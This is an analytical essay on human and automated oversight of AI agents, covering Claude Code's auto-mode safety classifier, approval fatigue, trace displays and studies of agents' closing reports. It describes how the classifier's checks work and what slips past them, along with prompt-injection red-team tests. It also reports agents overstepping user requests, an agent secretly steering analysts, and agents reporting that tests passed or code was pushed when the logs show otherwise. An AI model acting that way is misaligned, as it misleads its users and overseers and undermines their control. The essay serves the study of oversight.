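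The classifier in auto mode is a language model that judges each action before it runs. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which could contain hostile instructions. The classifier has more than twenty rules on what to block, such as irreversible deletion or sending data outside the project. It also treats anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting the copies that colleagues share.

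The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. In March, Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But adding the second stage also let through more actions that should have been blocked. The two stages together missed 9 of 52 real cases (17 percent) in which the agent had gone beyond what someone asked for. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 30 percent.

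When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What a 97 percent approval rate can and cannot show

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. In August, its article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

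Users may well approve requests without checking them, but when harmful requests are rare, the approval rate alone cannot show that they do. The 3 percent of requests that users refuse doesn't show that they are catching dangerous ones, either. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, users refuse at least five harmless requests for every dangerous one, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way.

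*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99 percent. It examines every request and cannot get tired, yet it approves an even larger share than Claude Code's users do. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the requests differ from those in Claude Code.

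The ways users avoid prompts are more worrying than how they answer them. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are almost as permissive. Sixty-two percent had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found the same problem at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run every command that begins with "python".

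The 97 percent figure covers only the prompts that still appear, and a user with a broad rule never sees a prompt for many of the commands that could do the most damage.

### Approving plans and approving single actions

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, but only 3 percent of single actions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that people scrutinise some requests more than others, which is plausible. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, in ordinary language, and they know what the work is for. A permission prompt interrupts them while they are doing something else, and often shows a command that takes expertise to read.

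But the two percentages measure different things. A user who turns down a plan chooses "keep planning" and tells the agent what to change. Since a plan can nearly always be improved in ways that have nothing to do with danger, many of the rejections are probably requests for revision. To compare attention fairly, researchers would have to plant equally serious errors in plans and in single commands, and count how many of each users caught. Other researchers have tested adding friction to plans, which is a separate question.

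Engaging with a plan also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm programme. The researchers secretly made the agent favour one of two reasonable methods at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the favoured method 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

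A user who approves a plan in Claude Code does not necessarily review the actions that follow. The first option on the approval screen is normally to accept the plan and continue in auto mode, where a classifier checks the commands instead of the user.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For the August article, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran; it was a canary, like those airports routinely use to test baggage screeners. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

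The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
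| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 11 percent), compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. So the commands that got past the classifier were also harder than average for people to catch. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

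Testers also refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when that command appeared. If the timing was not random, testers who clicked quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, which would exaggerate the decline.

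Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Either they didn't read the commands, didn't see the danger, or didn't care what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. Asking less often would help with the decline in the share they caught, from 17 to 5 percent, but it would do little about the commands they missed from the start.

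### Why the testers may be unlike real users

The testers worked outside their own projects, which probably matters more than any other feature of the study's design. This weakens what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and intention. Someone who knows a project can tell that a folder holds the only copy of something, and has a reason to protect it. A paid tester has neither advantage, and might reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment can do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would at the end of a working day. Real users could therefore do better or worse than the testers, though 13.6 percent is so low that they could do several times better and still fall far short of the classifier.

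The experiment also measures only the hit rate, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this study. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent figure from March suggests that this classifier does not block everything, but that figure comes from other data and an earlier version. Anthropic also does not describe the dangerous commands or explain who chose them. If they resembled the examples in the classifier's rules, the classifier had an advantage.

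Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and published it on its own site. It also presents auto mode as a way to leave its newest models working for hours, and reports that business customers who use it complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). This commercial interest makes the study's undisclosed details more important. It does not make the numbers wrong, and a gap of 800 to 6 does not come from a convenient choice of statistic.

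Outside tests have measured other things. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on synthetic attacks against the classifier, which missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with hostile instructions in the material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks and the test shows little about how well the classifier works. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a rival approver and compares several systems, including auto mode. It ran the classifier on a different model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the comparison does not test the product that Anthropic's customers use.

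### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at ordinary use. From May to June 2026 it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

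This avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen it according to the danger of the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each command himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work in which a severe accident is possible, and would look worse even if manual review were safer. Auto mode users may also run longer sessions, with more chances for something to go wrong, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

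The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. In an invented example, users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 5 in each contain a severe, unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 80 manual sessions and 208 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes are equally safe. To rule out this kind of explanation, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions ran in each mode and how many of them it flagged.

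### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Six months before the August article, Anthropic had published a more favourable account of its users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which fits complacency less well. Users with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

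Anthropic's explanation is that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and a user who approves no individual actions may still be paying attention.

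The Tempe driver's job rested on the same idea, so that idea needs more support than a rise from 5 to 9 percent. The Decoder, a technology news site, drew the more modest conclusion that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Part of the rise also comes from how the modes work, because someone in Manual mode can refuse an action at the prompt, while someone using automatic approval can only interrupt. The beginners and the experienced users are also largely different people. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

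Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by the user's reason for stopping the agent. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17 percent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons that Anthropic lists, but such actions are rare, so it might not appear even if users were vigilant. The study shows that experienced users follow the work closely enough to correct it, which is some evidence against the idea that they click without looking, but it cannot show what share of dangerous actions they catch.

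The two sets of findings are compatible. The same developer could steer the agent attentively through a redesign and still approve a dangerous command without reading it, because she is thinking about the redesign.

### What clinical alerts add

Hospitals and clinics had a version of this problem long before coding agents existed. Medical record systems warn doctors about drug interactions and remind them of overdue tests, and doctors override between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts. People usually blame alert fatigue, a term that can refer to two mechanisms. One is overload, in which too many alerts arrive at once for the doctor to tell which are useful. The other is desensitisation, in which a doctor responds less and less to an alert after seeing it for months.

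Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate possible causes of alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder. For each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, acceptance fell by 10 percent. The number of patients and visits made no difference. They also followed six newly introduced reminders month by month and found no decline in acceptance.

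The 30 percent drop applies to each additional reminder per visit, so it compounds. If a clinician accepts 20 percent of reminders and starts to receive two more per visit, the model predicts that acceptance will fall to about 10 percent (0.20 × 0.7²). This is an association across clinicians in ordinary practice, and those who received more reminders may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The drug alerts give weaker evidence because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, so the rate had almost no room to fall.

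Approving a permission prompt is the easy response for a developer, as overriding an alert is for a doctor, because it lets work continue. If the comparison holds, fatigue depends more on how many requests people get at a time, and how many of those are redundant, than on months of exposure. Claude Code's prompts are often redundant, since an agent may run the same test command twenty times in an afternoon. The clinical results support a narrow allow rule for that command, which removes the repeated prompts and leaves unusual requests visible. Timing may also matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, participants typically dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Permission prompts have the same problem by design, because they appear in the middle of a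 task.

### Supporting the overseer or replacing her

Auto mode mostly replaces the user as approver. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the similar feature in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In the Codex illustration, interruptions fell from 720 to 3. For Claude Code, Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

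For a user who was approving everything anyway, switching from permission prompts to auto mode is clearly an improvement. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so the agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions in auto mode for the same number to get through. Longer runs mean more actions, but the reported rise in finished work is only 25 percent.

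In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Its emphasis had shifted by August, when it wrote that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure. Both statements can be true, because the August comparison was between the classifier and typical users. In the August article, Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. It also warns in its documentation against using auto mode in place of review on sensitive operations.

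Following that advice replaces the classifier with a person. A user can switch to Manual mode, where the classifier does not review commands, or stay in auto mode and write an "ask rule", which forces a prompt for a certain kind of command, such as publishing code. Claude Code applies the first check that matches, so according to the documented order, a command covered by an ask rule goes to the person and not to the classifier. If that person is no more attentive than the testers were, the weaker reviewer checks the most dangerous commands. For high-stakes work, it would make more sense to require both reviews.

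One good reason to have a person review commands is that users know what they meant, which the experiment could not capture. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses in March, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The testers had no intention of their own to check the dangerous command against, because it was not part of any task of theirs, so their 6 catches out of 116 probably understate what a project's owner could catch.

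A supportive design would therefore use the classifier to choose which questions are worth the user's time. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started to build a system in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Auto mode does only part of this. It applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", although a limit can be lost if Claude Code later condenses the conversation. The user can also review recently blocked actions and approve one. But auto mode normally asks the user for a decision only after repeated blocks, when the user may have been away from the work for an hour and be out of the loop in Endsley's sense. Nobody has published a hit rate for people in that position.

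Auto mode now also nudges Claude Code to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions depend on them. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. Asking fewer questions interrupts the user less, but it also gives them fewer chances to learn what the agent is unsure about.

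### The rollout and Willison's objections

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a research preview for one business plan. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large organisations and API users still had to opt in. Anthropic has since dropped that distinction for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, which from version 2.1.283 start in auto mode on every plan unless a user or administrator has set something else. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, confirmed this on 12 November and lists exceptions that start in Manual mode, including unattended runs and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. In an update of 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude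 apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although the data in its article come only from Claude Code.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he objects to relying on the classifier, which still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the claims about hostile instructions, and describes an attack through a malicious software package that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

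Limiting what the agent can reach, as he prefers, has a practical advantage over both human and automatic review because it does not depend on anyone judging a command correctly. It can also remove most of the prompts. In the Codex illustration, the sandbox handled 93 percent of the actions without any review. The remaining 7 percent are harder because the agent needs something outside the sandbox, and someone still has to decide whether to allow it.

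## Reading the record of what a computer-use agent did

A permission prompt shows the overseer one action before it happens. A trace records the whole run, so it can show a mistake that isn't visible in any single action, such as a price the agent guessed. The claim that more transparency will make agents safe to oversee therefore depends largely on whether people can find errors in a trace. Several studies have tested this with computer-use agents, which click, type and scroll through websites as a person would.

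### What Magentic-UI shows

Magentic-UI is Microsoft's research interface for a computer-use agent. The agent can use a web browser, run code and handle files, all in an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. If a user asks for museum tickets, Magentic-UI first proposes a plan, which the user can edit, for instance to insist on the museum's own website. While the agent works, the user can take over the browser to get it past a page where it is stuck. The agent must ask for approval before an irreversible step such as paying. At the end, it gives an answer and a summary of how it got there, for the user to check.

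The text part of the trace contains the task, the steps of the plan, a description of each action, and a summary of each group of actions. The visual part contains a live view of the browser during the run and screenshots taken at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

To edit, take over or refuse approval, users need to know that something is wrong, and many would have to read the trace to find out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that several skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also oversaw the agent before it started work, by setting limits and planning with it, as well as monitoring and reviewing what it did.

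### Errors that people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, which several of the researchers had helped to build. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The researchers checked whether person and agent together got each task right, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

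| Task | Wrong results | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | An item missing from the cart |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price it could not find |

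The one wrong food order shows how a person can check the trace and still miss an error. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant read that line and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log was a sensible place to look, but it was the agent's own description of its work, so a longer one would not have helped. The participant would have caught the error by looking at the cart.

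The aquarium task was harder to check because the answer was a total, which hid the errors. In six runs the agent guessed the child's ticket price. The family in the task visits four times, so a guess that is $5 too high changes the saving by $20, and the answer still looks plausible. Three of the six participants noticed the guess, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

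It is not always clear what counts as a wrong answer in tasks like these. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. One of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes, and decided that five was good enough. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so strict marking cannot explain 10 failures in 12. The study did not compare these results with those of the agent working alone, so it cannot show how many errors the participants prevented.

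### Three shorter displays

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries of it by hand. In the second study, participants looked at finished runs and said whether the agent's answer was correct. The original trace was always available beside the summary.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots when clicked. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with each one ticked off. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that nobody in the family wanted to bring guests to the museum.

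| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart did worst on wrong answers, perhaps because the process it showed could still look reasonable. Participants who had accepted a wrong answer repeatedly said that it did. An agent can open the right page on the right website and misread it, and the flowchart will look the same as if the agent had read the page correctly.

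*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints about agents, proposes that interfaces organise actions by goals and sub-goals instead of listing them chronologically. This would make a trace easier to scan, but the flowchart shows that grouping actions too neatly can hide the errors inside each group. The study also proposes building the display around the user's expectations for how the agent should do the task, which is closer to the specification display.

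The specification display's lead is uncertain. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The percentages on wrong answers come from 23 verdicts per display, so 39 and 65 percent are 9 and 15 verdicts. Participants also spent longer with the specification and went back to the original trace more often, so they may have caught more errors because they checked more thoroughly. On average, they liked the original trace least of the four displays, but those who ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

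### A checklist that raised confidence

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark an uncertain one, and a red cross one that the answer contradicted. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per run.

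The researchers reported their results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread of the data. One divides the difference by the standard deviation and then shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

*g* = (1 − 3 / (4*f* − 1)) × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and *f* is the number of observations minus two. When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which the correction changes to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

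| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all verdicts that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because participants rejected fewer right answers, not because they caught more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with both the ordinary trace and the new display. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display, which raised the total number of correct verdicts from 35 to 37.

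Participants' confidence also became less informative. With the ordinary trace, they were more confident on average when they accepted a right answer (5.1) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.6), so low confidence in an approval was a reason to check it again. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. If these averages hold up, a deployer who sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would have found many of the missed errors with the ordinary trace but hardly any with the new display.

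The green ticks are a likely cause, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. They had filled in the checklist from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly described it as met. The participant with the pizza order at least had to find the false line in the log, whereas the checklist would have shown it at the top in green.

### What samples of twelve can show

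The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have moderately reduced accuracy or greatly improved it. "No meaningful effect" here means only that the study did not find one. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18.

The time saving is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero, and it applies only to errors that participants found. Across all verdicts, the new display saved 12 seconds. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several verdicts from one person as if they came from different people. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Few people would do that in everyday use, so it may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

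Samples this small can show how oversight fails, but a deployer cannot use them to estimate how often the same failures will happen among its own staff. One participant believing a false line in a log is enough to establish that this happens. In the second study, six participants excused a wrong answer because the process looked sensible, which is a pattern worth designing against.

### Meeting fewer problems and correcting more of them

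In a larger study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants oversee agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how the user delegated the task and how closely the user stayed engaged. The strategy affected how often participants were exposed to problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct those actions once they were visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong increase in successful interventions during the run.

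Letting people edit an agent's plans can reduce the harm that gets through, as making the agent more reliable can, even if users are no better at catching it. That is a good reason to allow editing, but it doesn't help with the problems that planning fails to prevent. Chen and colleagues found that whether users intervened in those depended partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that called for judgement. No strategy was best on all the subjective measures.

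*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found something similar using 16 websites built for the study. Each site had one "dark pattern", a design that pushes people into a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, on the other eight by watching recordings they could pause or skip. When overseeing the agent, participants avoided ten of the patterns more often than when working alone, and two less often. Everyone avoided the other four in both conditions.

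Much of that improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier unsupervised test, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, participants overseeing it made the safe choice between 25 and 82 percent of the time. People working alone also found these five patterns the hardest, and participants did better with the agent on four of them, often by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected.

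But participants noticed less of what was on the page. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. A trace can easily encourage it, because it records what the agent did but not the options the agent passed over. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies similarly complained that they could check the facts the agent cited but could not tell whether it had missed a better source.

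### How far an agent's report matches its actions

People who don't read the trace usually read the agent's closing report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The software around the agent records each action automatically, so the agent does not write the log.

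A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. The researchers also asked a language model to reconstruct each log from its report. The model scored 0.20 on a scale from zero to one, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions.

These figures make the reports sound worse than they are, because a useful summary wouldn't list all 59 actions. The reconstruction score also compares numbers of actions, so a list of four actions that was right in every detail would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, against a log of 59. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how short the reports are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that omissions were a poor sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. After they adjusted for the length of the session and the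 numbers of actions and claims, the share of actions missing from the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer did so.

False claims are more worrying than omissions. One report stated that all tests had passed, but the log showed that the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another said that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. It is unclear how common false claims are. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 56 percent. The model had been far too lenient, so they drew no conclusion from its count.

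They also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They sorted the steps in the plan, the log and the report into six kinds, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

repair index = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log,

where a step "fits" if it appears in the same order. Imagine an agent that plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps fit the plan and one of the two fits the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

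In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the log better when agents stuck to their plans, and to resemble the plan when agents abandoned it. Part of this link may come from the measure itself, because a log with only one or two kinds of action will fit both the plan and the report badly. Adjusting for the length of the three records barely changed the result, but that does not directly account for the variety of actions in the log.

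If the pattern is real, it affects anyone who approves a plan and later reads that the agent has completed it. The agent's report would be most misleading when the agent departed from the plan. All of this evidence comes from coding agents, whose users can at least inspect the code. Someone who sent an agent to compare ticket prices may have only the trace to inspect.

### Evidence from outside the agent's account

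The fruit-fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed had a better kind of display. The agent calculated the speed of the fly's leg from its position and smoothed out the noise. It then labeled the leg as moving when the speed was above a cutoff of 20, and as on the ground when it was below. A trained classifier could have used more information, such as the fly's posture. But the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could see the cutoff as a dotted line on the graph and judge whether it suited the signal.

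The labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, since a fly also moves its legs to groom itself. Ryo's graph therefore shaded the periods of walking, taken from a separate file, so he could compare the labels with them. Like his check that left and right legs alternate, this comparison tested the agent's result against something known about flies, without relying on the agent's description of its method. Knowing what to plot also took expertise, and he would still have missed a shift of a single video frame.

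Showing people more of the agent's own account, or a tidier version of it, does not solve the problem. The flowchart made wrong answers look well founded, and the ticked checklist left the hit rate at 54 percent while people grew more confident in the errors they missed. The list of assumptions was more useful. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study praised it, and some used it to find errors, because it showed them choices the agent had made without asking. People also liked the links to the original websites because they could leave the trace and check for themselves.

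A developer could keep the checklist but have it tick an item only when there is evidence for it. The pizza order would get a tick only after a separate program had checked the cart, and "all tests pass" would get one only if the log contained a test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest a similar interface, which marks any claimed outcome that no action in the log verifies. It would have flagged the false report about the tests, but nobody has yet measured whether it helps overseers catch more errors.

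## Programmers who accept code with hidden defects

Code can be wrong even when a log proves that the agent ran the tests and that they all passed, because tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers code of this kind. In most cases the programmers submitted the faulty code, usually after some checks of their own and with high confidence.

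The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. They did not check everything, usually because the task mattered little, they were in a hurry, or the AI had done well before. One interviewee checked the system's work at first and stopped once it had proved reliable, which is complacency in the sense used for the Tempe driver. Another said that a long exchange with an agent can be mindless if the person mostly replies "yes", "no" or "fix this". Some interviewees knew they were skipping checks, while others realised it only when something went wrong, such as when one person's AI cited an article that did not exist.

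### Code that passed the checks

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python then took part in an experiment. Each did six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function directly into a file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run automated checks whose contents they could not see. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

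The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. In the remaining two it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and triggered a comment explaining the problem. Participants couldn't move on until the checks passed, so they had to deal with the visible defects. The silent defects tested whether participants would look for an error when nothing prompted them to.

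Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). The rate ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12, depending on the task. In the hardest task, the function had to merge class times that overlapped in the same room. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the function merged a class that ended at ten and another that began at ten into a single booking.

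Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

These were small exercises with planted errors, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Developers might check code more carefully on real projects that they have to maintain, but they would also have far more code to read.

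### Feeling careful, acting careful and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things people may mean by good oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks they checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer could see them do, such as reading the code, running extra tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight, in this study, means that the person found and fixed the defect. It records one outcome, whereas Sterz and colleagues' four conditions concern what an overseer is able to do.

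One task was to calculate what each member of a club owed. The function had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version also ignored refunds. Suppose a participant reruns the example in the instructions, asks the agent to check its work, and reports a confidence of five out of five. Her perceived and behavioural oversight are both high, but she has not found the defect. To expose it with a test, she would have to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and notice that the total was not zero. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible but would miss the error.

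The researchers tracked how far participants got in each silent-defect task. The tasks came in two rounds, and participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round.

| Stage | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
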